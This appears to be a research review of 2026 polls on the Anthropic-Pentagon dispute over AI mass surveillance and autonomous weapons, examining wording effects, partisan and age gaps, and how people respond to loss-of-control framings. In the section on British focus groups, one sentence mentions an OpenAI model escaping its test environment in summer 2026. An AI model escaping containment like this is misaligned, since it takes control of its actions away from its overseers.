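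Amodei had a different reason for each refusal. In the statement Anthropic published, he called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values and said the law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He said today's AI was too unreliable for autonomous weapons, though he thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. This objection only loosely matches the loss-of-control framing, because he was not warning that an AI system would resist its operators.

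Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, the German broadcaster DW reported. He objected to a company dictating terms to the military. Someone could therefore side with the Pentagon while opposing both uses of AI.

The courts have also disagreed. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon's designation was "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. That ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude, according to Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals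 court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

### Whose side people took

The think tank ITIF commissioned the earliest poll, reported in Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026). The interviews took place on 25 February, the day before Anthropic refused, so respondents judged whether the government should penalise the company when it had only threatened to do so. Of those polled, 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the dispute.

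Morning Consult also did the fieldwork for the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) sponsored by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards and had taken a side in the dispute. The group's president, Brad Carson, had signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the designation, according to *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026).

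Two other polls asked about the company's relations with the military without asking about surveillance or weapons separately. They were Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) and a poll published in May by the market research firm EMI Research Solutions (2026).

| Poll | Dates and sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult | 25 February, 1,976 adults | May AI companies restrict uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, or must they give the military full access? | 53% may restrict, 29% full access |
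| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 6–8 March, 2,200 adults | What should the government do if a company refuses those two uses? | 41% negotiate, 16% ban the company, 12% force it to comply |
| Change Research | 8–12 March, 1,541 registered voters | Anthropic or Hegseth? | 47% Anthropic, 31% Hegseth |
| EMI Research Solutions | Spring 2026 | Should AI firms work with the government on national security or defence technology? | 31% support, 32% oppose, 37% neither |

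The even split in the last row is consistent with the other rows, because that question was about defence work in general. Anthropic's own position would count as "support", since Amodei's statement praised the use of AI to defend democracies and offered to keep supplying the military. The result is also uncertain, because support ranged from 22% to 42% across the several online panels EMI used. That gap is much bigger than the one between supporters and opponents.

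Change Research told voters that Anthropic limited military uses "to prevent misuse" and that Hegseth thought AI companies had a duty to support national defence without conditions. A voter could side with Anthropic without knowing what it had refused to do. Naming Hegseth also invited people to answer as supporters or opponents of the administration, and Republicans and Democrats did take opposite sides.

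ITIF slightly overstated one result. It said in a press release that 50% of Americans considered penalising Anthropic government overreach and 35% considered it necessary, but those figures cover only people who were aware of the dispute. Among all adults, 47% considered it overreach and 29% considered it necessary.

### Why agreement on surveillance ran from 54% to 76%

Pollsters got very different levels of agreement about AI surveillance within two weeks of each other. *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin’s Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) adds a result to those from the two Morning Consult polls. Data for Progress interviewed 1,251 likely voters on 6–8 March for Demand Progress, which campaigns against mass surveillance.

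| What people said about surveillance | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| AI mass surveillance is too dangerous (30% called it necessary for safety) | 54% | Morning Consult |
| They support limits on the government's use of AI surveillance tools | 57% | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| The government should not be allowed to track Americans continuously with AI | 62% | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
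| The government should not be able to force AI companies to give unrestricted access for analysing citizens' data | 66% | Demand Progress |
| Using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches | 70% | Morning Consult |
| They are concerned that AI could enable unprecedented surveillance | 76% | Americans for Responsible Innovation |

The 57%, 62% and 76% figures all come from the same 2,200 people in the same three days, so differences between the questions, rather than changes in opinion, account for at least 19 of the 22 points in this range.

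The 54% comes from a forced choice that offered safety as a reason to accept surveillance, while the 70% comes from a question about what the Constitution allows. A person can think warrantless monitoring is illegal and still think the country needs AI surveillance, perhaps with warrants. In the same poll, 46% said the government should use AI surveillance only on specific targets and with a court's permission.

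The 76% figure required the least commitment from respondents. The question began by saying that "some experts warn" of the danger, and the figure includes people who were only somewhat concerned. Without them, it falls to 47%, which would move it from the top of the table to the bottom. The choice of cut-off therefore affects this result more than the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon does.

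Three-quarters of Americans were concerned about AI surveillance and 57% supported limits on it, although Rocco's title says that three-quarters support limits. In YouGov's survey that June, too, many more people were worried about political abuse of surveillance than were willing to ban police facial recognition.

### Which objection was stronger?

Four polls had separate questions on surveillance and military AI. Three are in the previous table. For the fourth, the Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,397 adults by telephone on 19–23 March. It had no campaigning sponsor, and its questions did not mention the dispute.

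| Poll | Objection to surveillance | Objection to military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Morning Consult | 53% very concerned about mass surveillance of Americans | 54% very concerned about weapons that select and fire on targets without humans |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | 62% against continuous tracking of Americans | 57% against ever letting AI weapons decide alone to kill |
| Demand Progress | 66% against forcing companies to give access for analysing citizens' data | 53% against forcing them to give access for military operations |
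| Quinnipiac University Poll | 44% against the military using AI in surveillance for security purposes | 51% against it using AI to select targets |

Either objection can poll higher than the other, depending on the wording. The surveillance objection did best when the question said that Americans would be watched. Quinnipiac's question didn't say so, and some people surely pictured a drone over a foreign army. "Military operations" in the Demand Progress poll is just as broad, since it could mean anything from planning deliveries to bombing.

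Wording also shifts opinion on autonomous weapons within a single poll. Americans for Responsible Innovation found that 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment, while 11% disagreed. When it asked whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own to take a life, 29% agreed. At least 4% of the sample must have agreed with both, since the two shares add up to 104%. Some of them may have agreed out of habit, and others may have wanted human judgment as a rule, with exceptions such as shooting down missiles.

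Morning Consult's highest figure, 79%, was for a human always making the final decision before any use of lethal force. But only 13% opposed even researching AI-controlled weapons, while 49% wanted to research but not deploy them and 21% wanted to deploy them. In April, YouGov's *Technology and Society* (2026) tested a claim by Palantir, which sells AI software to the military, that AI weapons would be built anyway and that America's adversaries would not pause to debate them. Of 1,120 adult citizens, 60% agreed and 12% disagreed. People could agree with that claim and still want a human to make the final decision, but a pollster could easily report the result as public support for AI weapons.

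### What people fear about autonomous weapons

People who oppose autonomous weapons often give moral reasons. In December 2018, Ipsos found that 61% of people across 26 countries opposed them, including 52% in the United States. Amnesty International's *Public opposition to killer robots grows* reports that 66% of the opponents were most concerned that machines should not be allowed to kill, and 54% were concerned that the weapons would be unaccountable. The moral objection would apply even to a weapon that followed orders perfectly. Ipsos later repeated the survey and found almost the same overall opposition (Human Rights Watch, 2021).

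A University of Maryland survey came closer to testing the fear that such weapons would escape control. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports this survey of 1,202 adults, conducted between 30 July and 7 August 2025, half a year before the dispute. Respondents read a briefing on a proposed treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, judged arguments for and against it, and then gave their own view. Experts from both sides had checked the text.

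One argument for the treaty was that the risk of the weapons getting out of control is too high, and that nobody can know the full risk until armies deploy them. Each argument in favour convinced between 74% and 81% of respondents. The arguments against it, that the weapons might reduce civilian casualties and that a ban could give enemies an advantage, convinced between 60% and 64%. In the end, 74% favoured the treaty.

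At least 34% of respondents must have found a given counterargument convincing and still favoured the treaty, so the 74% support is firmer than agreement with a one-sided statement would be. The survey used the same process for rules on AI that makes decisions about loans or hiring, and 79% favoured a compulsory government test for bias and other faults. Support was 78% when the university asked about such tests in February 2026 without any counterarguments, so hearing them doesn't seem to have reduced support much.

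The out-of-control argument may not explain the support for the treaty, though. Everyone read all the arguments, so its effect can't be separated from that of the others. "Getting out of control" could mean a weapon that disobeys orders, but it could also mean a drone that hits the wrong house or a war that escalates too fast for generals to stop. Support for the treaty had also fallen from 81% in March 2024, a bigger drop than sampling error would usually produce. AI was becoming much more capable over that period, so one would not expect support to fall if fear of losing control were the main reason for wanting a ban.

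### How many people held both objections?

In the Americans for Responsible Innovation poll, 76% of respondents were concerned about surveillance and 75% wanted human judgment over lethal force, so between 51% and 75% gave both answers. If the two answers were unrelated, about 57% would have given both. That falls within the possible range, so the published figures don't show whether people who gave one answer were more likely to give the other.

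Stricter questions leave the overlap even less certain. Morning Consult found that 53% and 54% of respondents were very worried about surveillance and autonomous weapons, respectively, so the share very worried about both could be anywhere from 7% to 53%. The same people answered both questions, so Morning Consult could count how many gave both answers, but neither sponsor published that count.

Americans for Responsible Innovation asked one question about both uses together, and 66% of respondents wanted the military to adopt safeguards against using AI for domestic mass surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons. Survey researchers call such a question double-barrelled because people who care about only one half cannot say so, which makes the 66% an unreliable measure of joint concern. Only 57% of the same sample supported limits on government use of AI surveillance tools. At least 9%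 of the sample therefore wanted the safeguards without supporting those limits, and many of them were probably thinking of the weapons.

The best hint that the two objections go together comes from Quinnipiac's age groups. Opposition to both uses of AI was lower in each older generation. It fell from 69% in Generation Z to 32% among people born before 1946 for AI target selection, and from 58% to 29% for military AI surveillance. Most likely, individuals who opposed one use also tended to oppose the other, although these averages could hide differences within each generation.

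### Both objections are older than the dispute

Americans opposed autonomous weapons and warrantless surveillance well before Anthropic's refusal. The Ipsos and Maryland surveys show this for weapons, and AP-NORC's 2021 poll shows it for surveillance. The dispute could have strengthened these views, but the polls about it can't show whether it did, because the first came after Hegseth's ultimatum and none repeated an older question.

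People who knew about the dispute were more likely than adults overall to have an opinion on a penalty, but not clearly more likely to take Anthropic's side. The share who called a penalty overreach was 3 points higher among them than among all adults, and the share who called it necessary was 6 points higher. They also follow the news more closely than others, so even a clear difference in support for Anthropic would not have shown that hearing about the dispute changed their minds.

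News coverage usually presented the two refusals together, so few people would have heard about surveillance alone or weapons alone. This makes the dispute a poor natural experiment. Distrust of the government could also explain why someone held both objections. In the Americans for Responsible Innovation poll, about 60% of adults had little or no trust in the federal government to use AI surveillance without abusing it.

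## Who responds to which framing?

In American polls from 2026, Democrats objected to AI surveillance more than Republicans did, but the size of the gap depended on the question and probably on who was president. Rules to keep AI under human control had almost equal support in both parties. Age may be a better guide than party to which framing people respond to. Young Americans were more opposed to military AI surveillance than older Americans were, but less supportive of rules to keep AI under human control.

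Nearly all of this evidence compares how different groups answer the same question, so it shows who already holds a view, not whom a message would persuade. Someone who already considers surveillance very dangerous has less room to become more concerned than someone who has barely thought about it.

### Is surveillance the more partisan framing?

In a poll that ITIF commissioned, 63% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans called AI mass surveillance too dangerous (Morning Consult memo, *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance*, 2026). In June the AI Policy Institute found the parties no more than 5 points apart on three statements about human control. These results come from different types of question, which may be why surveillance looks like the more partisan framing. The table groups similar questions together.

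| Type of question | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree | AI monitoring without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment | 74% | 71% | 3 |
| Agree or disagree | The most powerful AI needs an off switch | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| Agree or disagree | Congress should address the risk of losing control | 87% | 82% | 5 |
| Agree or disagree | Companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can control it | 84% | 83% | 1 |
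| Level of concern | Very concerned about government mass surveillance | 59% | 48% | 11 |
| Level of concern | Very concerned about weapons that fire without human involvement | 63% | 49% | 14 |
| Choice of two options | Mass surveillance is too dangerous, rather than necessary for safety | 63% | 45% | 18 |
| Choice of two options | Mandatory safety standards, rather than no regulation | 82% | 77% | 5 |

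The gap between Republicans and Democrats is no wider for surveillance than for human control in the agree-disagree questions, and no wider than for autonomous weapons in the questions about concern. Many of these gaps could be due to chance. The AI Policy Institute interviewed only about 340 Republicans, so a 5-point difference between the parties is within sampling error.

Question format alone can't explain the results, because both questions in the last two rows offered a choice, but only the one on surveillance divided the parties widely. The most likely reason is that one alternative was more appealing than the other. Safety is an attractive reason to accept surveillance, and 40% of Republicans chose that option, while few people in either party favored having no regulation at all.

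Republicans also tended to be more supportive of policies that the question linked to national security, including regulation. They were more likely than Democrats to support government tests of AI for national security risks (65% to 56%), export controls on AI (72% to 61%) and the deployment of AI-controlled weapons (35% to 16%). A surveillance message probably divides the parties most when it makes people choose between privacy and security.

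### Does it matter who is president?

Which party worries more about surveillance probably depends on which party holds the White House. In 2021, under a Democratic president, AP-NORC found that Republicans were 12 points more likely than Democrats to oppose warrantless monitoring of phone calls. In February 2026, under a Republican president, Democrats were 11 points more likely than Republicans to be very concerned about mass surveillance. The 23-point swing is only a rough guide because the 2021 question was about phone calls and the 2026 question was about AI.

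The Rutgers comparison is cleaner, although it is about AI in general. Between late 2024 and summer 2026, the share of Democrats with confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56% to 44%, while the Republican share rose from 45% to 56%. Overall confidence hardly changed. If people had been reacting to the technology itself, both parties would probably have moved in the same direction. The change of president is the obvious explanation, though Democrats may also have been reacting to AI companies' dealings with the new administration.

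Opinion on regulation was less partisan in the same survey, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanting strict rules. But the gap can be much wider when pollsters ask people to judge the government's record. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March, in which 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Republicans who want strict rules may be reluctant to say a Republican administration has failed to provide them.

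The Annenberg survey also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight issues better than Donald Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said she would have. The 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, but it was still a large partisan divide.

Ideology seems to matter less than party. Lundgren and Tallberg expected left-leaning people to be more supportive of government rules for AI, but left-right views made no difference to which proposals people chose. Their measure of ideology covered economic questions, such as income equality and public ownership, so it could have missed differences over policing and civil liberties.

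To separate the effect of who is president from the effect of the framing, a pollster could ask a random half of the sample about AI surveillance by the current administration and the other half about the same surveillance by an administration of the other party. If the party gap reversed, surveillance would be a worry of whichever party is out of power, not of Democrats in particular.

### The young and the old

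Voters aged 18 to 34 were less supportive than others of every control measure for which the AI Policy Institute reports their answers. Among them, 74% wanted an off switch, compared with 86% of all voters, and 77% wanted Congress to address the risk of losing control, compared with 84%. They were also less worried about AI in general, with 41% more concerned than excited about it, compared with 73% of voters aged 65 and over.

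The age pattern was reversed in Quinnipiac's March poll, where Generation Z was twice as likely as people born before 1946 to oppose military AI surveillance. A campaign against surveillance might therefore appeal most to young people, and a campaign about loss of control to older people.

That conclusion is tentative because the age patterns come from different polls. Quinnipiac's younger respondents may also have been objecting to the military rather than to surveillance, since they opposed AI choosing targets more than older people did, by as wide a margin. And young people were hardly resistant to an off switch, since three-quarters of them supported one.

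Women are more worried than men about AI, but there is little sign that the two groups prefer different framings. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited. Diffusion's *UK Compass*, a study by a research group that advises campaigners, found that women were 9 to 14 points more concerned than men about each of five AI risks. The gap on privacy was 11 points, and loss of control was not among the five risks.

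### Race and experience of the police

Guo and Kostka's Chinese readers objected more to surveillance of one person than of everyone. By the same logic, a surveillance framing should work best with groups that the police often single out, who also have more reason to fear surveillance.

Diffusion's British results don't follow that pattern, although they don't cover policing. YouGov surveyed 2,911 UK adults in November and December 2025, with extra samples of 250 Black and 250 Asian respondents. Ethnic minority respondents were more likely than White British respondents to trust the government on AI (31% vs. 16%) and slightly less likely to want strong regulation (79% vs. 86%).

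They were also at least 10 points more favourable to a national digital ID. On that question, respondents weighed easier access to services against a surveillance framing, the warning that an ID system would give officials and companies too much power to track people. Among all respondents, 51% chose the warning and 35% chose easier access.

This is weak evidence that minorities are less worried about surveillance. Ethnic minority respondents were much more likely to have used AI tools (80% compared with 57%), and Diffusion did not separate the effect of ethnicity from that of familiarity or age. Someone can want a simpler way to claim benefits and still object to facial recognition on their street. Combining Black and Asian respondents could also hide differences in how the police treat them. Ethnic minority respondents were slightly more cautious than White respondents about sharing health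 records with private companies, so their trust may not extend to everyone who handles their data.

Experience can make one framing believable without helping another, as it did for one participant in Diffusion's focus groups. Dionne, a Black British jobseeker, was rejected before she had finished submitting an application and concluded that AI must have been responsible. But she thought it was silly to imagine people becoming prisoners of AI. She could relate automated hiring to her own experience, but not a system that escapes control. Her story doesn't establish that AI rejected her, or that race had anything to do with the rejection.

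### Differences between countries

In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, the preference for safety over innovation was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). If they had no preference, chance would produce a result this strong about 7% of the time, so a small preference for safety is still quite likely.

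Agreement that AI requires regulation was highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India put more weight on economic growth. Alternatively, Chinese respondents may expect regulation to promote both innovation and safety, so having to choose between the two may matter less to them.

Chinese respondents were the most accepting of AI traffic policing in Wang and colleagues' survey, but Chen and Zhan's experiment suggests that surveillance warnings still work in China. Where people accept surveillance and hear few objections to it, they may learn more from a warning.

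Preferences about who should make the rules also vary by country. Respondents in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred governments to technology firms, while Brazilians slightly preferred the firms and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. A message that ends with a call for government tests might therefore be better received in Germany than in Brazil, even if both audiences find the danger equally believable.

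International rules present a similar problem for the loss-of-control framing. People in five countries preferred them to national rules, but Americans had no clear preference and the Chinese preferred national ones. China and the United States are the leading AI powers, so their agreement would matter most. Americans may still back a treaty when they aren't asked to weigh it against national rules, as most did in the University of Maryland survey.

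### Officials, professionals and experts

Across two surveys of local officials in the United States, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance between 2025 and 2050, 69% expected more misinformation and 64% expected weaker data security. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later.

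Some local officials who expected surveillance may have welcomed it, since local governments buy cameras for their police. But officials' policy views suggest that many had reservations. Stricter data privacy rules had the most support, with 80% of officials saying they would benefit the country, compared with 72% for rules to make AI safe, robust and fair, and 52% for audits for bias in hiring systems. The item on safe, robust and fair AI combines safety with discrimination, so we can't tell which mattered more to officials.

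The 83% is a share of respondents, so it isn't comparable with Zhang and Dafoe's figure for the public, which was an average probability. The officials' survey is more useful for comparing the parties, because both waves took place under a Democratic president. Democratic and Republican officials had similar expectations about most of AI's effects but differed more on policy. In 2022, 75% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans thought the government should regulate AI. A year later, after the release of ChatGPT, the figures were 84% and 68%, so the gap halved from 32 points to 16. Hatz and colleagues can't rule out causes other than ChatGPT's release, but opinion moved much further in that year than in most of the message experiments.

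Lundgren and Tallberg also compared elite respondents, who had high education, high income and a managerial or professional job, with everyone else. The elite group had a weaker preference for safety over innovation and a stronger preference for government over technology firms. People who benefit from new technology may worry less about how it could harm them. The researchers did not commit to this comparison in advance, so it is exploratory.

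Ordinary people can be more pessimistic than specialists about catastrophe, which may be why the argument from expert opinion did so badly in the AI Impacts poll.

British politicians and voters appear to be closer in their views. According to *Persuasion with Precision*, by the consultancy Teneo, both groups worry more about safety, misuse, fraud and loss of control than about jobs. This finding combines loss of control with very different concerns, such as fraud, so it reveals almost nothing about attitudes to loss of control by itself.

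### How six British audiences heard a loss-of-control message

Diffusion sorted its respondents into six groups by their attitudes to AI, then played them five messages. One, called "Long-term", argued for keeping AI under human control and building safeguards now. The other four were about an independent regulator, copyright, workers and innovation, so none of the five was about surveillance. Respondents moved a slider between 0 and 100 as they listened, with 50 as neutral.

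The control message averaged 53.9 after ten seconds, when the other four were between 61 and 63, and it finished lowest at 66.1. It did best among "Hopeful Regulators", who use AI a lot and trust the government more than most people do. Diffusion concludes that arguments about long-term risk engage people who already follow the technology but not others.

The ratings people gave afterwards don't fit that conclusion well. "Alarmed Populists", of whom 97% are concerned about AI and only 3% trust the government to control it, rated the message 77 out of 100, close to their 79 for the regulator message and far above their 61 for the innovation message. Diffusion used concern about AI to define the groups, so the most worried group would be expected to like a warning.

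Slider scores are also hard to interpret when a message describes something bad. Scores for the workers' message fell below 50 in two groups when it described companies replacing British staff. Diffusion interpreted this as dislike of the prospect rather than the message. But it interpreted low scores for the loss-of-control message as a failure to engage listeners, who could equally have been reacting to the thought of runaway AI.

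The focus groups are better evidence of resistance to the control message. In one session, a participant called it scaremongering and compared it to the Y2K panic, and another said that people could just pull the plug. But these sessions took place in April 2026, before an OpenAI model escaped its test environment that summer. An account of that incident, like the one in Engagious' revised script, might have addressed the second participant's objection.

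### Can hostility to billionaires unite opposed groups?

Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, the full version of the British study, recommends talking about the power of billionaires because this appeals to both the left-wing Greens and the right-wing populists of Reform UK. When asked to choose, 63.5% of respondents overall favoured reining in the "unchecked power" of billionaires and wealthy corporations who use technologies like AI, while 27.1% favoured supporting the businesses, engineers and scientists who develop them.

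| Voting intention | Rein in billionaires | Support innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 90% | 6% |
| Labour | 62% | 31% |
| Reform UK | 55% | 34% |
| Conservative | 47% | 49% |

Majorities of both Green and Reform voters agreed, but the two groups were 35 points apart, a bigger gap than any between Democrats and Republicans in the table on surveillance and human control. The question proposed no particular rule and had no version that left out billionaires, so it can't show that mentioning them increases support for regulating AI. Some respondents may have agreed simply because they dislike billionaires.

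Diffusion calls attacking billionaires the only policy frame it tested that bridges the divide between Greens and Reform. It also reports that demand for stronger AI laws, at 85%, is shared by voters leaving Labour in every direction. If so, a plain call for stronger laws may unite people at least as well as an attack on billionaires.

The study's wording also changes between versions. The summary page for Diffusion's *UK AI Compass* describes the result as support for reining in "US tech billionaires behind AI", although the question did not mention the United States. It also gives the Labour figure as 73% instead of 62%.

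One version of the question accused billionaires of using AI to get richer at the expense of jobs and wages, and the other accused them of using it to "take over and control" people's lives and the country. Diffusion says the takeover version did slightly better among the most populist groups, but in its figures, support among Alarmed Populists was higher with the wealth version (91% to 85%). The takeover version had its biggest advantage among "Market Optimists", the group most excited about AI, whose support for reining in billionaires was 42% with that version and 31% with the wealth version. Each comparison included only a few hundred people, so the true differences could easily be much smaller.

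The takeover version tries to join the two framings by presenting loss of control as something that powerful people do to everyone else, which can include watching them. That could appeal to people who fear surveillance and find rogue AI far-fetched, but it would do less to explain why AI needs an off switch.
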